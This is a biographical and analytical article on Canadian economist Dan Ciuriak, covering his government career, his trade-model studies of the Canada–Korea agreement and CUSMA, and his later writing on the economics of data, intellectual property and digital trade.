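# Dan Ciuriak: from Canadian trade ministry economist to writer on data and AI

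## Education and government career, 1977–2008

Dan Ciuriak is a Canadian economist who worked for the federal government for 31 years, on financial regulation and later on trade, and has since written about the economics of data and artificial intelligence. He specializes in free trade agreements, treaties in which countries cut tariffs and other barriers to each other's trade and often set rules on investment, intellectual property and data. The rules on data and intellectual property matter to AI because they affect which countries' companies earn economic rent, which is income from an asset beyond what it takes to keep that asset in its present use. A company may earn such rent when rivals cannot copy its data or software. FWD50's *Dan Ciuriak*, a speaker profile from a conference on digital government, lists his research focus as trade and innovation and the economics of the "data-driven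 economy".

Ciuriak took a master's degree in economics at McMaster University in Hamilton, Ontario, in 1977 and then joined the public service. The C.D. Howe Institute (2013), a Toronto think tank that had just made him a research fellow, gives the year of the degree. He retired in 2008 after 31 years in government, according to the institute's *Dan Ciuriak*, so he seems to have joined straight from university.

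Most accounts of Ciuriak's career come from institutions that host him, and they date few of his posts. Three official publications fill some of the gaps: the *1997 APEC Economic Outlook* (APEC, 1997), *Trade Policy Research 2003* (Curtis and Ciuriak, 2003), and a study of a possible treaty with South Korea (Ciuriak and Chen, 2007). In the table, DFAIT is the Department of Foreign Affairs and International Trade, now Global Affairs Canada, and APEC is Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation, a forum of Pacific Rim economies.

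| Date | Degree or post | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | Master's degree in economics, McMaster University | C.D. Howe Institute |
| 13 years, including 1983–1990 | Department of Finance | FWD50 for the length, C.D. Howe Institute for the dates |
| No date | Finance Counsellor, Canadian embassy in Bonn | FWD50 |
| Four years, including 1997 | Deputy to the chair of the APEC Economic Committee | FWD50; APEC for 1997 |
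| May 2003 | Senior Economic Advisor, Trade and Economic Policy and Trade Litigation, DFAIT | Curtis and Ciuriak |
| No start date; in the modelling division by September 2007 | Director of Modelling and Research, DFAIT | FWD50 for the title, Ciuriak and Chen for the division |
| Until 2008 | Deputy Chief Economist, DFAIT | C.D. Howe Institute |

FWD50 lists the Bonn embassy post after his Finance years without assigning it to a department, while the C.D. Howe Institute counts it among his DFAIT positions. If his 13 years at Finance ran from 1977 to 1990, the posting probably fell in the early 1990s, because APEC ministers did not create the Economic Committee until November 1994. The World Economic Forum's *Dan Ciuriak* is the only profile that lists the Finance title Chief of Financial Institutions. The profiles are the only evidence for the title Deputy Chief Economist.

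### The 1992 reform of financial law

From 1983 to 1990 Ciuriak worked in the Finance Department's Financial Sector Policy Branch. He directed its Financial Institutions Reform Project and chaired the Inter-Departmental Legislative Review Committee. According to the C.D. Howe Institute, the committee guided the development of the 1992 reforms. A later notice by the institute (2021) lists the four statutes as the Bank Act and separate acts for insurers, for trust and loan companies, and for cooperative credit associations.

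Canadian law had long divided banks, trust companies, insurers and securities dealers into separate "pillars", each with its own line of business. By 1990 the division was becoming less meaningful. Glorieux and Andrews (1991), of the Conference Board of Canada, told a House of Commons committee that classifying institutions by customer, product or market was becoming more useful than classifying them by function.

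The reform let the pillars compete. According to Department of Finance Canada's *1997 Review of Financial Sector Legislation* (1996), institutions could now enter new lines of business, in-house or through subsidiaries, and market the services of affiliates and independent firms. Insurance was a partial exception, and in 1996 the government decided to keep restricting its sale through bank branches.

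Before the new law, trust and loan companies had only the powers that their founding documents expressly gave them, and anything they did outside those powers was legally void. Under the new law, according to Department of Finance Canada's *Trust and Loan Companies Act Explanatory Notes* (1990), a company had the powers of a natural person and could do whatever the Act did not forbid. If it broke the Act, it faced sanctions, but the transaction remained valid. The minister had to approve any purchase that took an investor above 10 percent of a class of a company's shares. The drafters also widened the test of control to include "control in fact", so that an investor could be deemed to control a company without owning most of its votes. Most of these provisions were common to all four statutes.

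Parliament passed the four acts as a package in 1991 and they took effect on 1 June 1992, as *Bank Act Reform* explains, so accounts of the reform use both years. Earlier versions of the Bank Act lapsed after ten years unless Parliament renewed them, but the government set the package's first expiry date at 31 March 1997 because of the scale of the 1992 changes.

When that review came, the Finance Department concluded that the framework was generally working well and should stay largely intact. The department was judging its own legislation, though it had consulted widely and received more than 30 written briefs. The House of Commons finance committee later gave a more mixed assessment. Insurers now owned trust companies and banks, and a British Columbia credit union owned a bank, so the old barriers between types of financial institution had clearly come down. But the independent trust companies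 had almost vanished, and the committee thought that changes meant to help them compete with the banks "in many ways came too late".

Ciuriak's own contribution to the reform is hard to isolate. The statement that his committee guided it comes from the C.D. Howe notices. The dates given for his service in the branch end in 1990, the year Gilles Loiselle, the Minister of State for Finance, issued the policy overview and introduced the first of the bills.

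### Economic analysis for trade policy

His move into trade is better documented. In 1997 he was Coordinator, Asia Pacific Research, at DFAIT, and John Curtis, the chair of APEC's Economic Committee, thanked him in the *Economic Outlook* for his help and for the final editing. The School of Public Policy's *Biography of John M. Curtis* (2016) identifies Curtis as DFAIT's founding Chief Economist. The two worked together for years afterwards.

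A Korean institute drafted the *Outlook*, which drew on simulations comparing ways of freeing trade. The simulations used a computable general equilibrium (CGE) model, a system of equations fitted to data on whole economies. In these simulations, worldwide free trade raised income in the APEC region by more than US$67 billion. The gain was still more than US$62 billion if the APEC economies opened their markets to everyone and asked for nothing in return. It was about US$52 billion under a preferential area, in which members cut tariffs only for each other. Free trade agreements are preferential in this way, and Ciuriak spent much of his later career estimating their effects.

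At DFAIT he became responsible for economic analysis to support trade negotiations and trade litigation. His work on negotiations included a study of free trade with South Korea. Canada and South Korea opened talks on a free trade agreement on 15 July 2005. Two years later, in *Preliminary Assessment of the Economic Impacts of a Canada-Korea FTA*, Ciuriak and his colleague Shenjie Chen used a CGE model to estimate the effects of removing tariffs. They updated a database of the world economy from the Global Trade Analysis Project (GTAP) at Purdue University and removed the trade protection it recorded between the two countries. The model then recalculated trade, output and welfare, and the difference from the starting point was the estimated effect of the treaty.

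DFAIT officials told a Canadian House of Commons committee that eliminating tariffs alone could have raised Canadian exports to Korea in 2005 by nearly 60 percent, and that an agreement would have added $1.6 billion to Canada's gross domestic product that year. Their analysis has the same design as Ciuriak and Chen's, although the officials may have used a different run of the model.

Such an estimate is of limited use to a negotiator. It assumes that every tariff is removed, whereas real treaties exempt sensitive products. It also leaves out any effect a deal might have on services and investment, which the study discussed in separate sections. The talks were already two years old when the study appeared, so the study could inform the bargaining and the public debate, but not the decision to begin negotiating.

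### The *Trade Policy Research* series

DFAIT also published *Trade Policy Research*, an annual collection of papers by officials and outside academics. Ciuriak edited it with Curtis in its earlier years and alone for the 2006 and 2007 editions. The C.D. Howe Institute credits him with the editions from 2001 to 2007, and the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), the think tank he joined in 2016, adds the 2010 edition. The federal publications catalogue lists him as editor of the whole series. It also lists issues for 2010 and 2011 and includes a note that the 2008 and 2009 editions were never published.

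Most of the 2003 volume concerned the Doha Round, the negotiations then under way at the World Trade Organization (WTO). Marc Busch and Eric Reinhardt wrote about how the trading system settles disputes, and Keith Maskus asked whether governments were taking the protection of intellectual property too far. Ciuriak and Charles Gastle contributed five essays on globalization, including one on why some poor countries enter a phase of rapid catch-up growth and others drop out of it. The deputy minister for trade, Leonard Edwards, stated in the foreword that the authors wrote in a personal capacity and did not speak for the government. This gave officials some freedom to question policy in print, and Ciuriak used the same freedom in his best-documented paper from these years.

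### A century of anti-dumping law

Dumping, in trade law, usually means selling a product abroad for less than it costs in its home market, and an anti-dumping duty is an extra tariff meant to cancel the difference. Canada passed the first anti-dumping law in 1904. In *Anti-dumping at 100 Years and Counting*, an article in *The World Economy*, Ciuriak (2005) asked why governments used these duties so little at that time but so much by 2005.

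Ciuriak (2004) describes Canada's 1904 anti-dumping law in a 26-page draft that he took to a symposium at the University of Michigan while he was Senior Economic Advisor at International Trade Canada, as the trade ministry was then named. The law let customs officials impose a "special duty" without going back to Parliament. The duty equalled the gap between a good's fair market value and its selling price in Canada, up to half the ordinary tariff for most goods. If a machine sold for $100 in its home market and $80 in Canada, and the ordinary duty was $30, the gap was $20 but the special duty was capped at $15. It applied only to goods that Canadians also made, and nobody had to prove that a Canadian producer had suffered harm. The main motive was pressure from US Steel on the Canadian steel industry. The House of Commons passed the final bill in one day without comment, and the Senate spent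 its time discussing false teeth, cheap buggies and poor-quality American horses.

Economists later justified anti-dumping as the international counterpart of competition law, which stops a dominant firm from driving out rivals with low prices. Ciuriak found official support for that idea in the European Union and in the agreement between Australia and New Zealand, both of which have replaced anti-dumping between members with competition law. The United States, the heaviest user of anti-dumping, rejected the link. Ciuriak concluded that in practice anti-dumping is a tool of political economy, a convenient way for governments to shelter industries that imports have hurt.

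Ciuriak linked the spread of anti-dumping to exchange rates. He pointed out that the surge followed the collapse of the Bretton Woods system, under which the dollar had been convertible into gold, as well as the successive trade rounds that took ordinary tariffs away from governments, which is the usual explanation. After the collapse, exchange rates among the major currencies began to swing widely, and the swings did not simply offset differences in inflation. When a currency rises in this way, domestic producers lose ground to foreign rivals who have become no more efficient. The damage is greatest in commodities and standardized manufactures, where buyers choose on price and where anti-dumping cases cluster. On a charitable reading, he wrote, anti-dumping duties work as a circuit-breaker that relieves pressure on the trading system.

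The argument rests mainly on timing, but tariffs were falling in the same decades that exchange rates became unstable, so timing cannot separate the two causes. The Canadian evidence is also hard to interpret. After free trade with the United States began in 1989, the Canadian dollar fell in real terms, which should have led to more American petitions, but their number fell. Ciuriak argued that the American boom of the 1990s made rising imports easier to tolerate.

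The free trade agreement of 1989 created binational panels to which Canadian exporters could appeal American duties. The panels sent about two-thirds of the cases back for reconsideration, compared with estimates of 22 to 40 percent for the ordinary American trade court. Duties came down in almost every Canadian case that a panel sent back. Ciuriak decided that the evidence did not support a firm conclusion about whether the panels had also deterred American industries from filing petitions, although a claim of deterrence would have suited his department. Petitions against Canada fell 39 percent, from 2.6 a year in 1980–1988 to 1.6 a year in 1989–2002, but petitions against other industrial countries, which had no such panels, fell 49 percent.

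In the draft, Ciuriak also expressed a reservation about the CGE models his division would use for Korea three years later. These models assume that markets are in equilibrium. If exchange rates are far from equilibrium, removing one distortion, such as an anti-dumping duty, may not make an economy better off. Ciuriak thought this made it very difficult to reach definitive judgments from the models. However, he added in a footnote that they probably understated the cost of American anti-dumping law.

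The published article is nine pages long, and its abstract covers the history and the puzzle of proliferation but not the panel figures. It has had few readers, and RePEc's automated citation index page, *Dan Ciuriak*, lists five works that cite it. One is a 2014 article on whether anti-dumping addresses "unfair" trade. Ciuriak wrote it with Derk Bienen and Timothée Picarello after he had left government and become a consultant.

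## Consulting and the modelling of trade agreements

After he left government, Ciuriak continued to estimate the effects of trade agreements as a consultant and think-tank fellow. He is director and principal of Ciuriak Consulting Inc. in Ottawa. None of his profiles gives the year he founded it, but it was in business by February 2013, when the C.D. Howe Institute described him as working with public and private clients around the world. According to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada, the firm analyses trade, finance, industrial policy and economic development. In 2021, the C.D. Howe Institute noted that his experience also included economic analysis for lawsuits, both private and between states, and training in trade modelling.

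His World Economic Forum profile mentions two reviews. One, for the African Development Bank, concerned manufacturing policy in East Africa. The other, which the profile doesn't name or date, concerned Canada's support for business research and development. The most likely match is Industry Canada's *Innovation Canada* (2011), produced by an expert panel that the government appointed in October 2010 to examine its spending on research and innovation. Six panel members signed the report's covering letter (Jenkins, Gupta and colleagues, 2011), but Ciuriak did not. If this was the review, he worked on it in some other role.

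Three co-authors recur in his modelling work. Jingliang Xiao is the firm's research associate responsible for policy modelling. The C.D. Howe Institute's page *Jingliang Xiao* lists joint studies on a proposed US border tax, trade retaliation and an American withdrawal from the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA). Ali Dadkhah is a lawyer in British Columbia with a master's degree in international law and economics. Much of the work consists of reading treaty text closely, which helps explain why the team includes a lawyer. Dmitry Lysenko worked with Ciuriak to measure how uncertainty about market access affects trade in services.

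Ciuriak has held several fellowships alongside his work at the firm. The C.D. Howe Institute made him a research fellow in February 2013 and a fellow-in-residence in October 2014. The institute's vice-president for research expected his modelling to help it evaluate Canada's recent trade agreements (C.D. Howe Institute, 2014). It reappointed him in March 2017 (C.D. Howe Institute, 2017) and again in July 2021. He was a senior fellow there by the time he gave a keynote at Benefits Canada's *2025 Alternative Investment Conference* (2025).

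He was a fellow of the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada by 2018, and the foundation named him a Distinguished Fellow for 2021–23 (APF Canada, 2021). He was an associate of the Munich firm BKP Development Research & Consulting by October 2014, and the 2025 conference profile lists him with BKP Economic Advisors. He is also a fellow of the Balsillie School of International Affairs in Waterloo, Ontario, though his profile there gives no starting date.

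### How a model study of a treaty works

The best-documented example of his method is *Quantifying CUSMA* (Ciuriak, Dadkhah and Xiao, 2019), a study of the Canada–United States–Mexico Agreement (CUSMA), which replaced NAFTA in July 2020. The study used a CGE model, as Ciuriak had for Korea at the trade department. The data in such a model cover what industries buy from each other, what households and governments spend, and what countries trade. Its equations describe how buyers and producers respond when prices change.

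Ciuriak and his colleagues first built a baseline, a projection of the world without the new treaty. They took GTAP data for 2014, grouped into 32 industries, and extended them to 2025 with growth forecasts from the International Monetary Fund. They assumed that NAFTA stayed in force and included two other agreements that some or all of its members had already joined: a World Trade Organization agreement on customs procedures, and the Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP), a Pacific trade treaty that includes Canada and Mexico but not the United States.

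The next step is to turn the treaty text into numbers the model can use. This is simple for a tariff but much harder for CUSMA's rules of origin, which set how much of a product must come from North America for it to cross the borders duty-free. NAFTA required 62.5 percent of a car's value to be North American. CUSMA raised the share to 75 percent and also required 40 percent of the value to come from plants paying at least US$16 an hour.

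Average pay in Mexican car assembly was US$7.34 an hour, so many Mexican cars would fail the wage test. Mexico's trade minister expected about 30 percent of American auto imports from Mexico to pay the ordinary US tariff of 2.5 percent. The modellers therefore entered a new tariff of 0.75 percent (30 percent of 2.5 percent) on all American auto imports from Mexico.

Services have no tariffs, so the modellers used an index of restrictions published by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). They combined it with a measure of what trade lawyers call "water", the gap between how open a market is now and how open a treaty obliges it to remain:

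barrier = OECD restriction score + 0.4 × water

"Water" is the gap between the restrictions a government applies and the stricter ones its trade commitments allow. The government can close that gap without penalty, so water measures the risk that a foreign supplier will lose access. Ciuriak and Lysenko first estimated the weight on water at 0.5, and the team adopted a revised estimate of 0.4.

For Canadian financial services, CUSMA lowered the combined barrier by 11.3 percent. The modellers put the existing barriers at the equivalent of an 18.5 percent tariff, so they cut the cost of trading those services by 2.1 percent (11.3 percent of 18.5 is about 2.1). For business services, CUSMA weakened some of the earlier commitments on access, and the same calculation gave a cost increase of about 2.4 percent.

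The modellers then enter all these changes together and solve the equations again to find a new set of prices at which supply matches demand in every market. How much trade changes depends largely on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily buyers switch between domestic and foreign versions of a product when their prices change. In the CUSMA study, the changes began in 2020 and the team measured the difference from the baseline in 2025.

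### The results for CUSMA

The study found that all three countries would do worse under CUSMA than under NAFTA. It also compared CUSMA with a scenario in which NAFTA lapsed, using the team's 2017 study of an American withdrawal. In that scenario, Canada and Mexico still traded freely with each other under the CPTPP. Each welfare figure in the table is the lump sum that, at the old prices, would have the same effect on households as the treaty.

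| Country | Real GDP under CUSMA | Welfare under CUSMA | Real GDP if NAFTA lapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | −0.40% | −US$10.8 billion | −0.49% |
| Mexico | −0.79% | −US$14.9 billion | −1.09% |
| United States | −0.10% | −US$17.4 billion | −0.10% |

These are differences from the baseline, so in a growing economy they would appear as slightly slower growth. Canada agreed to admit more American dairy and poultry, and it raised the duty-free limit for parcels from C$20 to C$150. The treaty therefore opened some markets, but its stricter rules of origin outweighed these gains.

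Ciuriak and colleagues explained that a free trade agreement could do almost as much damage as having none because of the kind of barrier involved. A tariff mostly moves money from buyers to a government, which can spend it. Rules of origin make companies buy from costlier suppliers and keep records to prove where their parts came from, which wastes money rather than transferring it to anyone.

In the model, the United States also got some of what it had sought. Shipments by American car and parts makers rose by 1.9 percent, while those of their Canadian competitors fell by 0.6 percent. American export prices rose relative to import prices, which passed part of the cost to Canada and Mexico. Stronger intellectual property rules moved about US$460 million more in welfare to the United States. However, American services shrank as manufacturing grew, and total output still fell.

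Much of this depends on judgment. The team assumed that the complexity of the new car rules would add 1 percent to the cost of vehicles and parts traded within North America, and that paperwork would add 1 percent to the cost of other industrial goods. The second figure drew on published estimates that complying with rules of origin costs between 2 and 7 percent of a product's value, but those estimates cover the full cost of such rules, and CUSMA only tightened existing ones. Goods measures account for more than 90 percent of Canada's estimated loss of output, so a lower compliance cost would shrink the loss considerably.

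The modellers had fewer costs to guess in the 2017 withdrawal study, because the main change if NAFTA lapsed would be the return of tariffs whose rates were already known. The CUSMA estimates are therefore less certain than the withdrawal estimates beside them in the table, and the gap between the two is small, at 0.09 percent of GDP for Canada.

The three governments amended CUSMA (called USMCA in the United States) in December 2019, and the team revised its work in *Quantifying the USMCA as Amended*, dated February 2020. The estimates barely changed, with Canada's loss of output going from 0.404 to 0.396 percent.

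### Why other economists found gains

Three months before the C.D. Howe study appeared, the US International Trade Commission, a federal agency that assesses trade agreements for Congress, published a much more favourable estimate. It found that CUSMA would raise American GDP by 0.35 percent, or US$68.2 billion, and add 176,000 jobs (USITC, 2019). In *The Trade and Economic Impact of the CUSMA*, Ciuriak (2020) compared four studies of the treaty, including his own, and tried to explain why they disagreed.

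| Study | Compared with | Effect on real GDP |
|---|---|---|
| USITC | NAFTA in force | United States +0.35%, or −0.12% without the gain from lower uncertainty |
| Ciuriak and colleagues | NAFTA in force | Canada −0.40%, Mexico −0.79%, United States −0.10% |
| IMF | NAFTA in force | Canada +0.02%, Mexico −0.01%, United States 0.00% |
| Global Affairs Canada | NAFTA lapsed, US metal tariffs in force | Canada +0.249% |

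The gain the commission estimated came from provisions that bar governments from restricting data flows across borders or requiring companies to store data locally. Few such restrictions existed in North America, so the treaty removed little. The commission reasoned that a promise never to impose a barrier still has value, because companies can plan without fearing it. Research suggested that such a promise is worth about half as much as removing the barrier. *The ITC's USMCA Report* (2019), a post on a trade law blog, quotes the commission's example: if a local storage rule would hurt trade as much as a 10 percent tariff, a promise not to adopt it is worth as much as removing a 5 percent tariff.

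The commission used a more cautious weight of one quarter in its main estimate, which would make the same promise worth 2.5 percent. Raising the weight to one half increased the estimated gain in American GDP to 1.21 percent, while setting it to zero turned the gain into a loss of 0.12 percent. Farm Foundation's *Does the ITC Oversell the USMCA* (2019) likewise traced the commission's gain to this one assumption.

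Ciuriak accepted the method but declined to apply it to data. Canada and Mexico had already made similar promises in the CPTPP, so CUSMA mainly bound the United States to what it was already doing. The commission acknowledged this problem in its report. Ciuriak also pointed out that governments were still deciding how to regulate privacy, competition and taxation online, and that nobody knew which future rules the treaty would forbid. The United States had also begun to define national security so broadly that all three governments could probably restrict data on those grounds. The blog post questioned whether any of the three had even been considering local storage rules.

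These objections are good reasons to expect a smaller gain than the commission estimated, but they do not show that the gain is zero. Ciuriak conceded that an American promise on data would help all three economies to some extent. He also left out an effect in the other direction. CUSMA did not stop the United States from imposing tariffs on its partners in the name of national security, and its sunset clause ends the treaty after 16 years unless the parties extend it. The tariff threat and the sunset clause both discourage companies from investing in Canada or Mexico to serve the American market. None of the four studies quantified the tariff threat. Ciuriak and his colleagues considered any estimate of the lost investment too speculative and called this a major caveat to their results.

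Without the uncertainty effect, the commission's figure for the United States and the C.D. Howe figure are almost the same, at −0.12 and −0.10 percent. This supports Ciuriak's estimate, because the commission analysed the treaty separately and in more detail. But both teams used GTAP data and models of the same family, so their estimates may share some errors.

The Canadian government found a gain from CUSMA because Global Affairs Canada compared the agreement with a world in which NAFTA had lapsed and American tariffs on steel and aluminum remained. Ciuriak reproduced that comparison with his own team's estimates, in which CUSMA cost Canada 0.396 percent of GDP, the end of NAFTA would have cost 0.494 percent, and the metal tariffs cost 0.109 percent. Compared with the combined loss of 0.603 percent from the last two, CUSMA looks like a gain of about 0.21 percent, close to the government's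 0.249 percent.

From this he inferred that the government's model would also have shown a loss of roughly 0.4 percent against NAFTA itself. The inference holds only if that model would have produced similar losses from the end of NAFTA and from the metal tariffs. Ciuriak thought this reasonable because tariffs are simple to model, but the department never published the figure that would settle the question.

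IMF economists found that CUSMA would have almost no effect on output. Ciuriak wrote that their model did not appear to let the amount of labour or capital change, so the treaty altered prices instead of production. He concluded that CUSMA was probably better for the three countries than no agreement, but not clearly better than the NAFTA they already had. He added that none of the models he discussed counted data as an asset, an omission that became central to his later work.

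### The full-employment objection

A more basic criticism of CGE models is that the standard version assumes wages adjust until everyone who wants to work at the going wage has a job. If imports close a factory, its workers move to other industries, so the results include the benefit of cheaper goods but no lasting unemployment. The results therefore tend to favour treaties that lower trade barriers. The Canadian economist Jim Stanford made this objection before Parliament about a study, not by Ciuriak, of free trade between Canada and Japan. The economists Pierre Kohler and Servaas Storm made it about forecasts for the agreement between Canada and the European Union.

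Ciuriak's CUSMA model only partly meets the objection. Employment in it can change, because people supply less labour when real wages fall. The team assumed that a 1 percent fall in real wages reduces employment by 0.35 percent. In the simulation, Canadian real wages fell by about 0.24 percent, which implies a drop in employment of about 0.08 percent, and the team reported a loss of 16,427 jobs. This loss represents only people who choose not to work at the lower wage, because the model does not include anyone who wants a job at that wage and cannot find one. The team warned that it might be understating job losses, because wages in the simulation fell by less than productivity, while in reality wages had generally failed to keep up with productivity.

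The CUSMA results show that a CGE model can produce a negative estimate. The direction depends mainly on whether the treaty lowers or raises the cost of trade, and Ciuriak noted that letting labour and capital respond makes both gains and losses larger. But for an ordinary agreement that cuts tariffs, displaced workers in the model would still move into new jobs at no cost, and the estimated gain would still be too high if many of them stayed unemployed.

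Modellers reply that no other tool traces a policy change through every industry and trading partner at once, and a British expert panel on trade modelling supported CGE as a core tool. Ciuriak and his colleagues also proposed checking their results by comparing the simulated changes in trade with those in GDP, and the changes in wages with those in productivity. They had more confidence in the results when these relationships resembled past experience. This check can expose an implausible result, but it doesn't account for unemployment, which the model leaves out.

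### Differences between firms

The CUSMA model also assumes that each industry is perfectly competitive and doesn't distinguish between more and less productive firms. Ciuriak knew the limits of this approach, having co-written *New-New Trade Policy* (2011), which drew policy lessons from theory about how firms in the same industry differ. In that theory, starting to export has an upfront cost that only the more productive firms can recover. When a foreign market opens, those firms expand and take business from weaker ones, so the industry's average productivity rises even if no firm becomes more productive.

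Some newer CGE models include this effect and can therefore show larger gains from freer trade. Ciuriak and his colleagues kept the simpler version, preferring to check that their results showed a link between trade and productivity that looked realistic. The theory is more visible in how he thinks about risk. A company that must pay in advance to enter a foreign market will hesitate if it might soon lose access, even when tariffs are zero. In the CUSMA study, the team warned that uncertainty about the American market would keep new exporters from entering, a loss the study's estimates do not include.

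## How he came to write about data and AI

Ciuriak came to data through his earlier work on whether trade agreements help or hinder innovation. In June 2013 he and John Curtis, his former colleague at the trade department, published *The Resurgence of Industrial Policy and What It Means for Canada* with the Institute for Research on Public Policy, a Montreal think tank. Industrial policy is government support for particular industries or technologies. In December 2015 they released a working paper, *The Impact of Trade Agreements on Innovation*, which dealt partly with intellectual property (IP). A stronger patent raises the expected profit from an invention, but it also makes existing knowledge more expensive for the next inventor, who may have to design around patents that cover only small improvements.

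In April 2016 Ciuriak became a senior fellow at CIGI in Waterloo. Its founder, Jim Balsillie, was a former co-chief executive of the company that made the BlackBerry phone. Ciuriak's work there included finding better ways to measure how Canada's trade agreements affected innovation. CIGI published his main proposal in December 2017 as *The Knowledge-based and Data-driven Economy*.

### What the trade models left out

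Canada had just put its agreement with the European Union into effect, was renegotiating NAFTA and the CPTPP, and was holding exploratory talks with China. Ciuriak wrote that nobody had estimated how any of these agreements would affect Canada's position in IP and data, and that the usual models could not estimate it. Adapting Robert Solow's remark about computers and productivity statistics, he wrote that the new economy could be seen "everywhere except in the trade models".

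He divided recent economic history by the kind of capital that mattered most. Machinery mattered most in the industrial era, and IP in the knowledge-based economy that followed. Data matters most in the data-driven economy, a label the OECD had also used, because companies need it to train AI systems. IP and data both favour superstar firms. When a product is slightly better than its rivals and costs almost nothing to supply to one more customer, a few sellers take most of the market and an even larger share of the profit. Countries without such firms pay economic rent to the countries that have them.

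The table sets out what Ciuriak found missing from CGE models and what he proposed to add.

| Missing from the models | Proposed addition |
|---|---|
| Market value of intangible assets | A ratio of market value to physical capital for each industry and region |
| Stocks of knowledge, and the research spending that adds to them | A running total like the one models keep for machinery, starting from an existing climate-policy model |
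| Strength of IP protection | An index built from yes-or-no questions about each country's law |
| Royalties and other income from assets abroad | Tables showing which countries own assets in which others |
| Data | A digital-intensity score for each industry, and estimates of the market share that leading digital firms could capture |

GTAP had no separate industries for software, media content or pharmaceuticals. Modellers had treated treaty chapters on IP and data as if they only lowered the cost of trading ordinary goods and services. Peter Petri and colleagues did this for the Trans-Pacific Partnership (TPP), the forerunner of the CPTPP, and based the size of the reduction on how much text the treaty devoted to each subject. Lower trading costs usually benefit both countries, but stronger patents can make one pay more royalties to the other. A model that treats stronger patents as a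 cost reduction may therefore get even the direction of the effect wrong.

### The proposed method

Ciuriak proposed combining Tobin's Q with a figure the models already contain, the replacement cost of the physical capital in each industry and region. Tobin's Q is the ratio of a company's market value (its shares plus its debt) to the replacement cost of its physical assets. If an industry's physical assets would cost $10 billion to replace and investors value its companies at $30 billion, Q is 3. The extra $20 billion is a rough measure of intangible assets such as patents, brands and databases. A treaty that strengthened patents or opened access to data would change that amount, and the change in wealth would affect consumption, investment and GDP.

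He wanted to connect IP rules with asset values by scoring each country's law before and after a treaty, with experts deciding how much each provision should count. Researchers would then test whether higher scores went with more business research or larger royalty payments. For data, he would rate each industry by its online sales, its spending on information technology, the share of its staff in digital occupations and its use of cloud services. The rating would help determine how much the industry saved when data could cross borders freely.

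He had already tried a rough version of the asset calculation. In 2011 the US International Trade Commission had estimated that returns to American capital would rise by 0.4 percent if China observed higher IP standards. Ciuriak applied this to the companies in the S&P 500 share index, then worth US$15 trillion, and discounted the extra returns up to 2035 at 8.3 percent a year. He calculated that American capital would be worth US$345 billion more. A conventional trade model would not record that gain, because it tracks production and income but not what investors think assets are worth.

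Ciuriak also wanted the models to report gross national product, which includes income earned abroad. A country with few data companies could buy shares in foreign ones, but the dividends would not count toward its GDP. He acknowledged that investors tend to prefer domestic shares and that foreign holdings carry currency risk.

Tobin's Q is the weakest part of the proposal. Share prices move with investor sentiment, and a high Q may reflect monopoly power as much as useful knowledge. Q also cannot separate the value of a company's data from that of its brand or staff. Ciuriak conceded that precise estimates might be impossible and suggested running the model over a range of plausible values. His CUSMA study, less than two years later, still used a conventional model.

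### Maria Ptashkina and the five modes of digital trade

Economists must decide when a country has exported data before they can include it in a trade model. Ciuriak worked on this problem with Maria Ptashkina, then a graduate fellow at the International Centre for Trade and Sustainable Development (ICTSD), a Geneva think tank.

Ptashkina earned her first degree, in international relations, from Russia's Higher School of Economics in 2012. Her curriculum vitae (Ptashkina, 2024) says she then spent three years as a trade researcher at the Russian APEC Study Center and the Russian Foreign Trade Academy before moving to Barcelona for graduate study. She held the ICTSD fellowship in 2017–18, completed a doctorate in economics at Pompeu Fabra University in 2023 and spent a year at Princeton. In 2024 she joined the University of Melbourne, which lists her as a senior lecturer. Her academic research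 is on preferential trade agreements. She was also the sole author of *Facilitation 2.0* (2018), a paper on e-commerce for the ICTSD programme that published her first paper on digital trade with Ciuriak.

That joint paper, *The Digital Transformation and the Transformation of International Trade* (2018), sorts digital trade by how the seller delivers the product and who the parties are. Ciuriak and Ptashkina gave examples in a shorter article, *Started the digital trade wars have* (2018).

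| Mode | What crosses the border | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Digital products that customers download, stream or use in the cloud | Netflix |
| 2 | Goods and ordinary services bought online | Amazon, hotel bookings |
| 3 | Goods and services that households sell each other through a platform | eBay, Airbnb |
| 4 | Freelance work that individuals sell to businesses | A German start-up hires a Philippine web designer through Fiverr |
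| 5 | Data that users supply in return for free services | Google, Facebook |

In the first four modes somebody pays, even if the statistics record the payment badly, but Mode 5 is barter. When a Canadian looks for winter tires on an American search engine, the company supplies the results free and keeps a record of the search, the user's location and the links the user opens. Canada has imported a search service and exported data, but neither side has issued an invoice, so the trade statistics omit both. The company adds the record to a database that it uses to sell advertising and train its software. The value of the data appears only indirectly, in the company's share price.

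Now suppose that a million Canadians each receive services worth $100 a year and supply data worth $150 to the company. Complete accounts would show Canada importing $100 million and exporting $150 million. The company would gain $50 million more than the users received. These numbers are invented, and real ones are hard to establish because no market sets a price for the services or the data. In the 2017 paper, Ciuriak inferred from the market values of Google and Facebook that their data was worth far more than the free services cost to provide. However, those values also reflect the companies' software and market power.

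In the article, Ciuriak and Ptashkina also explained why governments disagreed about data. The United States had the leading companies and wanted data to move freely. The European Union had fallen behind and focused on protecting privacy and limiting the disruption. China kept data at home, where its own companies could learn from it. The pair saw no obvious compromise and expected the digital economy to fragment. They suggested that small open economies form a group to revive talks at the WTO.

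They expected large developing countries to follow China, and smaller ones to accept free services and use foreign platforms to reach customers abroad. They wrote about developing countries again in an April 2019 policy brief, *Leveraging the Digital Transformation for Development*, which set out a strategy for the global South.

### "Is Data Treaty-Ready?"

Ciuriak applied the idea of mode 5 to Canadian policy in *Digital Trade: Is Data Treaty-Ready?*, which CIGI published in February 2018. He answered that it was not, and advised Canada to be cautious about binding commitments whose implications nobody yet understood.

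Ciuriak was mainly concerned with the TPP's rules on cross-border flows of data, including personal information, and on local data storage. Governments could depart from these rules for a legitimate public purpose if they did not discriminate arbitrarily or restrict trade more than necessary. He pointed out that experts disagreed about how much room this left. A government unsure of winning a dispute may decide not to regulate, which trade lawyers call regulatory chill.

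AI made the uncertainty worse, because governments did not yet know which rules they would need. If an algorithm predicts that someone will default on a loan or commit another crime, that person may need to see the program and its training data to contest the decision. Courts had also not settled who is responsible when a machine acting on its own causes harm.

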